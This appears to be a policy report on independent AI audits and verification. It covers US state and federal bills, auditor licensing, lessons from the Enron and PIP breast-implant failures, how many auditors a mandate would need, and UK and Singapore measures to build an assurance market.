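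The final text of SB 813 does not require any developer or deployer to hire an IVO, but it gives them a modest reason to do so. A court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system can consider an audit that followed one of the state's standards, though the audit does not decide the case. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding. But the act doesn't require the agency to inspect any IVO's audits, so a careless IVO could go unnoticed until somebody complains.

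An earlier version of the law would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law leaves the work to the agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also gives companies a say in the rules for their own auditors.

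AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. By 1 January 2029 the agency must open a public register, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. CalMatters lists the main duties:

- Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements for covered audits.
- They must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law.
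- They must meet rules on independence and may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

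The register could be expensive to run. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an analysis by the California Senate Appropriations Committee. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a three-person firm specializing in hiring tools probably could not. Fees based on an auditor's revenue from covered audits would be fairer.

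Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 provides for a study of independent verification before the state decides whether to set up a scheme. MLex (2026) reports that Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes to evaluate auditing and verification. A pilot would be especially useful if several firms audited the same system without seeing each other's results, because large differences between their findings would reveal problems that an application form could not.

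### The federal draft and the bill that followed

The most detailed American licensing plan is in section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The section would put the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, in charge of licensing IVOs.

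An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, how it would verify repairs and how it would keep its methods up to date. The director could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk.

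The draft defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard requires much more of an auditor than the Illinois act, under which the auditor determines whether a developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework. It also leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since two competent IVOs could accept the same test results but value a model's benefits to medicine differently.

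The audit duty would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They would need a licensed IVO within a year of the act's passage and an audit every six months after that. But the section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves only about two years of required audits. It also sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, so developers could be required to have audits before any IVO was licensed to do them.

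Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version as a bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with the missing deadline by starting the IVO duty one year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. It would also make the revocation rule fairer by letting an IVO keep its licence after a model fell short if the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

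The bill has two levels of outside scrutiny, both limited to developers that have crossed the same computing threshold:

| Developer's revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, by a competent third party that needs no licence |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed IVO's assessment of whether its protections are adequate, at least every six months |

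Both versions would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade insurers and small firms to enter the market, but it also removes much of the pressure that liability puts on careless auditors, so the government's own supervision would have to be stronger. The bill gives the government some means of supervision by letting it see unredacted reports and supporting files and order a new assessment to check an earlier one.

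**Effect on state law.** The June draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. State rules on using AI would remain in force, so Colorado's act and New York City's hiring law would probably be unaffected. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would instead override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for AI developers, but states would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors. The lender's auditors would still depend mainly on state supervision.

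None of this is law. The bill went to House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and MLex reported on 10 September that it had not advanced. A week later, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 other bills had reached the House floor. OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's two laws but want Congress to set national standards. The software trade group BSA has repeated its objection that standards are immature.

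### Enron, PIP and the auditors nobody checked properly

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed many licensed accountants. It approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts in outside partnerships and collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in.

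American accounting firms then largely supervised one another through *peer review*, in which one firm examined another's work. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen and found that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting professional standards. Andersen announced this result in January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

Congress responded that summer by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review the files of individual audits and judge whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. In 2024 they found serious gaps in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but inspectors still find many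 problems even though the auditors are experienced and their standards are mature.

The notified body in the breast-implant case was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation that had certified the quality system of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. It never tested the implants or examined the company's purchase records, where it could have seen that PIP was buying far too little approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

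TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years, and experts from other countries now help assess the notified bodies.

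An AI auditor could repeat the failure in the PIP case by reading the vendor's description of a credit model without checking which model the lender was using. The lender's bills from its software suppliers might be the equivalent of the purchase records, since they could reveal a second scoring model that the lender had not mentioned.

### What supervisors should inspect

Both cases suggest that supervisors should spend most of their time on completed audits rather than on manuals and application forms. For the lender's auditor, an inspection should cover:

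- **The evidence behind the opinion.** Inspectors should recalculate the approval ratio from the raw decision log and check that the auditor had compared the log with applicants' files.
- **Clean reports that look doubtful.** Complaints, incident reports or a later audit may point to a fault that the auditor missed.
- **Time and staff.** Timesheets would show whether the experts named in the application did the work or left it to trainees.
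- **Drafts and messages with the client.** A serious finding that disappeared between the draft and the final report needs an explanation.
- **Independence and security.** Inspectors should check the firm's financial ties and how it protects applicants' data.
- **Live work.** Inspectors should sometimes join an audit with little or no notice.

The supervisor should choose which audit files to inspect, because an audit firm would offer its best ones. Suppose a firm audits 20 lenders a year and does poor work on four of them. If inspectors pick five files at random, they have a 72% chance of opening at least one of the four. With eight files, the chance rises to 90%. Random selection also lets the supervisor estimate how common poor work is. Inspectors can add a few files that look risky.

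Penalties should increase in steps. A supervisor could order an audit firm to repeat an audit, bar it from auditing one type of system, or fine it, and revoke its licence only for dishonesty or repeated failure. If revocation is the only serious penalty, a supervisor may hesitate to use it. Andersen's collapse left more than 2,000 listed companies looking for a new auditor, with only four large firms to choose from. In a market with three qualified AI auditors, closing one could leave a third of the audits undone, so the supervisor should decide in advance who would take over its clients and whether its earlier reports would remain valid.

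## Working out the people, skills and firms needed

A supervisor can shut down a careless audit firm only if other firms can take over its clients. A government planning a mandate therefore needs to know how many competent auditors there are and how quickly more can qualify. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI development. NetChoice and two other technology groups similarly opposed the Illinois act, calling its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replied that the 2028 start date leaves enough time to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on which skills the audits need.

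### The team for one audit

Suppose the lender's credit model is due for a full audit and the audit firm budgets 400 hours. At the $150,000 assumed earlier, that comes to $375 an hour. The firm might divide the hours like this:

| Skill | Work on the credit model | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and statistics | Recalculate approval ratios and test how scores respond to changed inputs | 120 |
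| Evidence and internal controls | Lead the audit, compare the decision log with applicants' files and check who can move the cut-off | 110 |
| Knowledge of lending | Judge whether the model's inputs and its definition of default make sense | 50 |
| Security testing | Try to alter a score or reach applicants' data without permission | 40 |
| Law | Turn fair-lending rules into something a statistician can test | 40 |
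| Understanding of affected people | Interview refused applicants and debt advisers about harms the data may not show | 40 |

Few people have all six skills. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* makes the same point about the narrower job of certifying a company's AI procedures. For *Going pro*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who generally preferred a team of specialists to generalists with a little knowledge of everything. "You cannot code for a world you don't understand," one auditor said. One reason for preferring specialists is that a team may not know at the start which expertise it will need.

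Specialists also have to understand one another. Suppose the law requires the lender to treat similar applicants alike. The statistician has to decide which characteristics make two applicants similar, and that choice can change the result. The gap in approval rates between ethnic groups might be 8 percentage points among applicants with the same income, but only 3 among those who also live in the same postcode. If postcodes closely track ethnicity, the second comparison could hide the discrimination the audit is meant to find. The lawyer and the person who knows the neighbourhoods should therefore help decide which characteristics to use.

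*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, reports a shortage of professionals who combine technical, legal, ethical and sector knowledge. Small assurance firms in particular have trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, so audit firms have to compete with those labs for it.

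The shortage is probably less severe for credit models, because banks have employed people to check their statistical models for years. One auditor interviewed for *Going pro* had worked with data scientists from finance and found their methods useful in other fields too. Audits of AI agents are harder to staff. Another interviewee described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A government that starts with lending and hiring can therefore draw on more people than one that starts with agents.

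### Who could do the work

| Supplier | Strength | Weakness or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Experience of testing evidence and signing formal opinions | They may want to sell consulting to the same client |
| Specialist start-ups | Detailed knowledge of AI, often of one kind of audit | Losing one large client could ruin them, and some also sell compliance software |
| Testing and certification companies | Long experience of checking things against standards | They may know procedures better than models, and each certificate brings in a fee |
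| Non-profit evaluators | Deep knowledge of advanced models | They depend on developers for access and on donors for money |
| Universities | New methods, and staff whose jobs don't depend on the client | They can be slow, and may want the company's data or research funding |
| In-house teams | Knowledge of the system and easy access to records | They work for the managers who want the system in use |

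Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no supplier is an obvious choice for the Illinois audits. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls. They can hire AI experts, but still have to fit those experts' work into a method that meets auditing standards. Evaluation labs have the technical knowledge, but they test models and don't usually report on compliance.

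Malackowski and Malackowski also argue that many labs have research relationships with developers, which they say the act forbids. That seems too strong, because the act bars a financial interest, and an unpaid research partnership may not count as one. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if clients saw its rivals as unsuitable.

Accounting firms have their own conflicts of interest. In November 2026, the UK's audit regulator warned them not to overhype their AI to sell clients extra services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

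An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire a start-up to do the technical tests, provided both were independent of the lender and its vendor. In-house teams can't provide an independent opinion, but their tests can save the auditor time. The auditor could repeat a sample of those tests and, if the results match, rely on the rest.

Independence rules also reduce the supply of auditors. Suppose ten firms can audit credit models and six have advised the lender or its vendor in the past year. Only four can take the job, and they may all be busy. NTIA acknowledged that looser rules might produce more auditors but worse audits.

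### What the UK's market figures measure

The UK has published the most detailed count of AI assurance firms. In 2024, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country. They employed about 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in. The consultancy Frontier Economics carried out the economic analysis.

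Most of the 524 firms are not independent auditors. The count consists of 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. Many sell advice, training or software instead of audits. The count leaves out universities and non-profits, some of which can do audits.

The number of assurance firms depends heavily on who qualifies as one. Frontier Economics earlier counted firms in data assurance, a related market, by searching company websites, and 77% of the firms matched a single keyword, according to ODI's *Data assurance market*. Such a count can include firms that advertise a service they have never sold. DSIT's 2025 roadmap gives the figure of 524 in its foreword but refers to "161 UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction.

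The staff figures are odd too. Specialists and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, an average of two or three each. That would be surprisingly few if the diversified group includes the large accounting firms.

The forecasts are even less reliable. In 2024 DSIT projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at about the rate of the previous five years. A year later it projected £18.8 billion, assuming the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 would have to average about 18% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% to reach the higher one. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how many audits the firms could carry out.

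A government planning a mandate would learn more by asking each firm how many relevant audits it finished last year, how many hours of staff time it could add, and which clients it would have to refuse because of conflicts of interest.

### The arguments over making auditing a profession

Nearly everyone interviewed for *Going pro* saw some benefit in certifying auditors or accrediting their firms. A lender that can't judge an auditor's work could at least look for a credential, and newcomers would know what to learn. One interviewee, who works on certifying auditors, wanted yearly audits to be compulsory from 2027, to give people about two years to build up the field.

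But the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT also heard good reasons not to rush:

- Practitioners don't agree on what an auditor must know or who should decide. Several suggested that their own organisation should do the certifying.
- An exam can go out of date. Someone who qualified by auditing CV screeners may know little about AI agents.
- A general certificate can make people overconfident. Its holder might approve a hospital's triage tool without understanding medicine.
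- Experienced auditors may not bother with a certificate they don't need, in which case holding one could become a sign of inexperience.

Certifying auditors also achieves little if the standards they apply are weak. One auditor complained that a company could meet some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with either very little effort or a great deal.

Rules that are hard to meet can also leave the market to large firms. One interviewee feared this when the EU set its audit rules for online platforms, and accounting firms later won most of that work.

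The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT recommend separate certification tracks in areas such as technical testing, risk management and law, plus modules for particular sectors. A statistician could then qualify to audit credit models without also having to qualify in law. The evidence for this approach is limited because many of the 15 interviewees sell audits, training or certification and so have a stake in the outcome, but separate tracks do fit the way audit teams work.

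DSIT wants an AI assurance profession, but thinks that setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature". It suggests starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than most other assurance work.

### Training and credentials in 2026

People who want to audit AI can already earn several credentials. BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity each train and certify auditors. ForHumanity also helped create a certificate in checking AI systems for harm to disabled people. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance that suits in-house staff better than outside auditors. In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched a credential in AI auditing for people who already hold certain audit qualifications.

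Clients can't easily tell which of these credentials are good. In September 2025 DSIT found that none of the certifications in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditor. It also reported research with the Alan Turing Institute showing that audit firms train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Public money could lower the fees, but the courses would still need to be made more practical.

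The UK is trying to agree on what auditors should know. In June 2026 it set up a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *One year on*, an event page from later in 2026, still described the skills framework as "emerging".

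A good qualification would include practical work as well as an exam. An examiner could give candidates a lender's decision log that omits 200 refused applicants, contains some duplicate entries and mixes scores from two versions of the model. A candidate who calculates the approval ratio correctly but doesn't notice the missing applicants isn't ready to lead an audit.

### How many auditors a mandate would need

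A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

auditors = systems × hours per audit ÷ productive hours per person

Suppose a mandate covers 6,000 systems, each needs a 400-hour audit every year, and one person has 1,400 productive hours a year after holidays, training and administration. The result is 6,000 × 400 ÷ 1,400, or about 1,700 full-time auditors. Changing the hours makes a large difference:

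| Assumption | Total hours | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 full audits | 2,400,000 | 1,714 |
| The same, with automated tools halving the hours | 1,200,000 | 857 |
| 2,000 full audits and 4,000 limited ones of 130 hours | 1,320,000 | 943 |
| The same mixture, with tools halving the hours | 660,000 | 471 |

Reserving full audits for the riskiest systems saves almost as much labour as the tools do, and a legislature can do it without waiting for better software.

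Most of the UK's 12,572 assurance workers don't carry out independent audits, so finding the 1,714 people needed may be harder than that figure suggests. A country with enough people in total could still be short of one skill. If each audit takes 120 hours of statistics and machine learning work, 6,000 audits a year need about 514 people who can do it. If only 300 are available, they can cover 3,500 audits a year, however many lawyers and accountants the country has.

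The number of auditors needed also depends on when audits are due. If every audit were due between January and March, each auditor would have only about 350 productive hours for the work, and the mandate would need nearly 6,900 people for those three months. A regulator can avoid this peak by spreading the due dates over the year.

### Which tasks AI tools can take over

AI tools can do much of the reading, matching and calculating in an audit, but each task needs a new check:

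| Task | What the tool does | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Finds the policies, contracts and minutes relevant to each criterion | A person reads the source of every finding, plus a random sample of what the tool ignored |
| Matching records | Compares every log entry with the applicant's file | The auditor plants some mismatches in a copy of the records and sees whether the tool finds them |
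| Calculating and testing | Writes and runs code for ratios and robustness tests | Someone reproduces the main figures with separate code |
| Judging a chatbot's answers | Scores thousands of answers against a rule | People score a sample without seeing the tool's scores |
| Drafting the report | Turns the findings into a first draft | The lead auditor traces each statement back to the evidence |

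People still have to choose the criteria, decide how serious a fault is and take responsibility for the audit opinion. An interviewer may also need to win the trust of a loan officer who is afraid to criticise a manager.

For this reason, halving the hours could be harder than it sounds. Suppose 240 of the 400 hours go on tasks that a tool can speed up. To halve the audit, the tool would have to save 200 of those 240 hours, or 83%. If it saved 120 of them and the new checks took 20 hours, the audit would still take 300 hours, and the mandate would need about 1,290 people. Better tools could save more, as long as checking their work doesn't take up the time they save.

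Sampling the documents a tool did not flag can still miss many relevant ones. Suppose the tool searches 10,000 customer complaints and flags 300 as about the credit model. The auditor then reads 300 of the other 9,700, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. By the rule used earlier for clean tests, up to about 1% of the unflagged complaints, or 97, could still be relevant. The auditor could add complaints with known answers to measure how often the tool misses them, but these have to resemble real ones, because a tool that flags "your algorithm rejected me" may miss "nobody would tell me why".

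The measure built into a tool can also be wrong. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics, according to DSIT. If every audit firm used the same faulty tool, they would all make the same mistake, and so would a regulator who rechecked their work with it. Regulators should therefore use a different tool for at least some of their checks.

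An auditor should also avoid relying on a tool made by the company under audit. METR faced this difficulty at OpenAI, where it used a model involved in the incident to read the transcripts. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT ask whether AI systems that evaluate other AI systems should themselves need certification, and who would certify them. Until someone settles that, the audit report should at least name each tool and version, describe what it did and give the error rate the auditor measured.

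## Helping a domestic assurance market to form

Suppose a small audit firm is considering training a statistician to audit credit models. The training would cost $60,000 in fees and lost work. It would earn the firm an extra $25,000 a year for four years if lenders have to buy audits, and nothing if they don't. On average, the firm gains only if the chance of a mandate is above 60% (60,000 ÷ 100,000). Meanwhile, the legislature hesitates to pass a mandate because there are too few auditors.

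Economists call this a coordination problem. Both sides would be better off if both acted, but neither wants to act first. A $30,000 training grant would bring the firm's break-even point down to 30%, and a law with a fixed start date would make the firm more confident of finding customers. A government may well need both. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors limit both supply and demand in that market.

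### Giving auditors customers

A phased mandate is the surest source of demand, because lenders can't decline to buy. But it works only if audit firms believe it will start on schedule. The US defence department published the first version of CMMC, a scheme for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity, in January 2020. It announced an overhaul in 2021 and did not start writing the requirement into contracts until November 2025, so firms that had trained assessors early waited almost six years. Even then, fewer than a hundred firms could do the outside assessments that tens of thousands of contractors would eventually need.

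Postponement has the same effect. A testing organisation that hired staff to assess biometric systems for the EU's original date of August 2026 would have had to find them other work until December 2027, and it may be slower to hire next time.

A government would do better to fix the mandate's start date and vary its scope with the supply of auditors. If it instead promised to start once there were enough auditors, each audit firm's customers would depend on whether other firms also trained people. With a fixed date, the duty could start in January 2029, covering the 200 largest lenders if auditors were scarce and all 400 if they weren't.

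A government can require assurance through procurement without imposing a new duty on private companies, by refusing to buy AI that hasn't been independently examined. techUK points out that most organisations buy their AI instead of building it, so the purchase is a good time to ask for evidence. Britain's experience with cybersecurity suggests that procurement requirements help but don't spread far. Since 2014 the government has required some of its suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. In a government survey about a decade later, only around 3% of businesses said they had one.

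Regulators can also reward companies for being audited. A banking supervisor might skip part of its own examination if a lender had a recent audit from an approved firm, much as California will let courts consider an audit that followed a state standard. This costs the government little. But the reward attracts companies that want protection as well as those that want to find faults, so the supervisor has to recheck some of the audits it accepts.

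### What insurers can and can't do

Insurers have helped create testing industries before. American fire insurers helped pay for the electrical testing laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. They had a direct interest in accurate tests because they paid the claims for fire damage.

techUK reported in June 2026 that insurers were taking AI assurance into account when deciding what to cover, but gave no figures. Some insurers have moved the other way. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for an audit.

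Even a willing insurer may not be able to offer a discount large enough to pay for an audit. Suppose a policy would pay $3 million if a lender lost a discrimination case, and an audit would cut the yearly chance of that from 2% to 1%. The audit would save the insurer $30,000 a year on average, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount larger than that, which is too little to cover a limited audit at $50,000. But if 40 lenders use the same vendor's model and split the cost of one $150,000 audit of the vendor, each would pay $3,750. Insurers could therefore create demand for audits of vendors sooner than for audits of individual lenders.

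Insurers also lack data. Fire insurers saw thousands of similar fires and could learn which tests predicted them, but there are still few AI claims, and one faulty model could produce claims from all 40 lenders at once. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. RUSI, the British think tank, concluded in 2021 that it had done less to improve customers' security than people had hoped. A government could help by giving insurers anonymised incident reports, but it shouldn't count on insurers to replace a mandate.

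### Helping firms to do the work

Grants are the most common way to support the supply of assurance, but they are often better at producing tools than at finding customers for them. In 2024 DSIT, then Britain's technology ministry, ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. The teams finished in March 2025 and their solutions are public. A better measure of success would be how many employers or lenders have since paid someone to use them.

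Shared facilities can save more money than separate grants. If ten firms each spent $200,000 building a test set of unusual CVs, they would spend $2 million on much the same thing, whereas one public set might cost $400,000. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* offered £4.5 million for work of this kind. Part of any shared set has to stay secret, so a public laboratory could keep that part and run the tests for auditors.

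Software can be shared too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its evaluation framework, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that sustained government support for Inspect would lower costs for new firms and give British firms an advantage, because they could hire people who already know Inspect.

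Standards take years to write, but auditors need not wait for all of them. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of tech policy, as saying that the accountants' standard ISAE 3000 can already apply to AI, though people still debate whether it is sufficient. Somebody also has to decide how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable.

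Trial audits give auditors practice on real systems and teach companies what an audit involves. In December 2026 a British national security fund backed a pilot by the company Conscium that will test AI agents against simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment, according to Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026). Singapore has gone furthest with trials, while Britain has concentrated on the assurance profession.

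### Britain's roadmap

In its roadmap of September 2025, DSIT identified four obstacles to a market for third-party assurance:

- **Quality:** buyers can't easily tell good services from bad ones, and technical standards are still developing.
- **Skills:** firms struggle to find people with the right combination of knowledge.
- **Information:** companies are reluctant to share data with auditors, or have never kept the records an auditor needs.
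- **Innovation:** there are few places to do joint research, and weak market incentives to invest in it.

DSIT promised four corresponding measures: a consortium to work towards a profession, a skills framework, a map of the information that different kinds of assurance require, and an £11 million innovation fund.

The list of obstacles omits weak demand, and the roadmap doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. DSIT expected demand to grow as companies adopted more AI. There may be some hidden demand, since Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* observes that businesses lack confidence that their AI systems comply with the law. But a worried lender could ask a lawyer or do nothing instead of buying an audit. The roadmap lowers the cost of training a statistician like the one in the opening example, but does little to help that statistician find clients.

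### Why DSIT started with people

Of the three quality controls described earlier, DSIT chose to start with credentials for people, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for certifying methods or accrediting firms.

Auditors combine methods differently for each client, so certifying a method covers only part of an auditor's work. A certificate could also imply that experts agree on a method when they don't, and it would make the method harder to improve. Certification might also be slow and expensive, as it was under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the expense.

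Assurance firms can't be accredited until there are standards to accredit them against. DSIT thought the most feasible first step was accredited certification of an assurance firm's management system, and UKAS, the national accreditor, was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems.

Starting with people has a precedent in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for different security specialisms. But ICAEW notes that this approach depends on training and qualification providers entering the market. Qualifications also don't affect who chooses and pays the auditor, so a lender looking for a lenient firm could find one staffed entirely by registered professionals, as Enron did.

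DSIT's work on information may be more useful to auditors in the short run. It listed what they need to see: the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how the company monitors and changes the system, and who governs it. If the lender had this list before signing with its vendor, it could require access in the contract. DSIT planned only voluntary guidelines at first, and said it would later explore ways to get companies to follow them.

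### Where the £11 million went

DSIT said the innovation fund would open for applications in spring 2026. A ministerial statement, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), aimed the fund at the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. According to the OECD's policy database, the fund should pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes, among other things (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026)).

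Most of the money appears to have gone to one institution. DSIT's procurement notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (January 2026) announced a £10.5 million contract (before tax) for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it without competition, saying no other supplier was technically suitable.

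NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described it as part of the fund's £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 is left for everything else. NPL could pass some of its share on, because the contract includes helping companies to develop and validate assurance products. In September 2026 techUK still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications".

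There is a good argument for spending the money this way. An audit firm has little reason to pay for research into whether a fairness test is reliable if its rivals can use the answer for free. But a centre costing about £2.6 million a year won't give those firms any customers. It was also still choosing its first problems in the autumn. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes a call for evidence, open until 9 October, to help NPL decide.

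### The consortium and the change of government

The consortium began work in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's founding members as BCS, UKAS, the standards body BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. Industry has a separate advisory group led by techUK.

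These members know how to build a profession, but some have a stake in how this one is set up. BSI sells certification, for instance, and BCS registers IT professionals. The founders include no organisation representing borrowers, job applicants or patients, whose complaints could show which skills auditors lack.

A month later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Work on the roadmap, which DSIT wrote, has continued despite the merger. In September techUK reported that the code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map were all under way. The programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* on 10 November included a video address by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and a speech by an official from the merged department.

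These are signs that the government is keeping the roadmap, but they are not a new commitment. The consortium's initial one-year term ends in June 2027, and the government's decision on whether to renew it will be stronger evidence either way.

Other public money has reached the field. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported £2.7 million to help regulators develop their expertise. In August 2026 the government opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI. Salvador's *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (2026) reported that one is for security testing of AI agents. The £100 million covers the life of the whole scheme and pays for research and development, so it's unlikely to give auditors the steady work that yearly audits would.

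Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose to fill the gap in demand through procurement. AISI would help set requirements for auditing AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would certify firms that met them, and public bodies would have a list of suppliers to choose from. The certificate could then help those firms win private clients. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit first, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

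### Singapore's trial audits

Singapore's government started by releasing AI Verify in 2022, a testing framework and software kit that companies could use on their own systems. It combined technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with checks on a company's procedures, grouped under 11 principles. It set no pass mark and did not guarantee that a system was safe. In 2023 the government made the software open-source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it, with large technology companies among the foundation's members.

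The original kit could test models such as the lender's credit scorer, but not chatbots. The foundation added a separate toolkit for large language models in 2024. In February 2025 it launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. DSIT cited the pilot in its roadmap as a way to turn emerging practice into shared norms.

The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms from several countries. The deployers included a hospital and a bank, and they brought applications that were in use or close to it. The foundation's report in May 2025 drew four practical lessons, which would apply to the lender's customer chatbot as follows:

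- **Test what matters in context.** A wrong interest rate is a bigger risk for the lender than a rude joke, although general safety tests look mostly for things like the joke.
- **Expect to make the test data.** Few deployers had suitable data, so the lender and its tester would have to write realistic questions together.
- **Look inside the application.** If the chatbot gives the wrong rate, the fault could lie in the language model or in the step that retrieves the lender's price list. Testing only the final answer won't show which.
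- **Use AI judges carefully.** People still have to check a sample of the scores.

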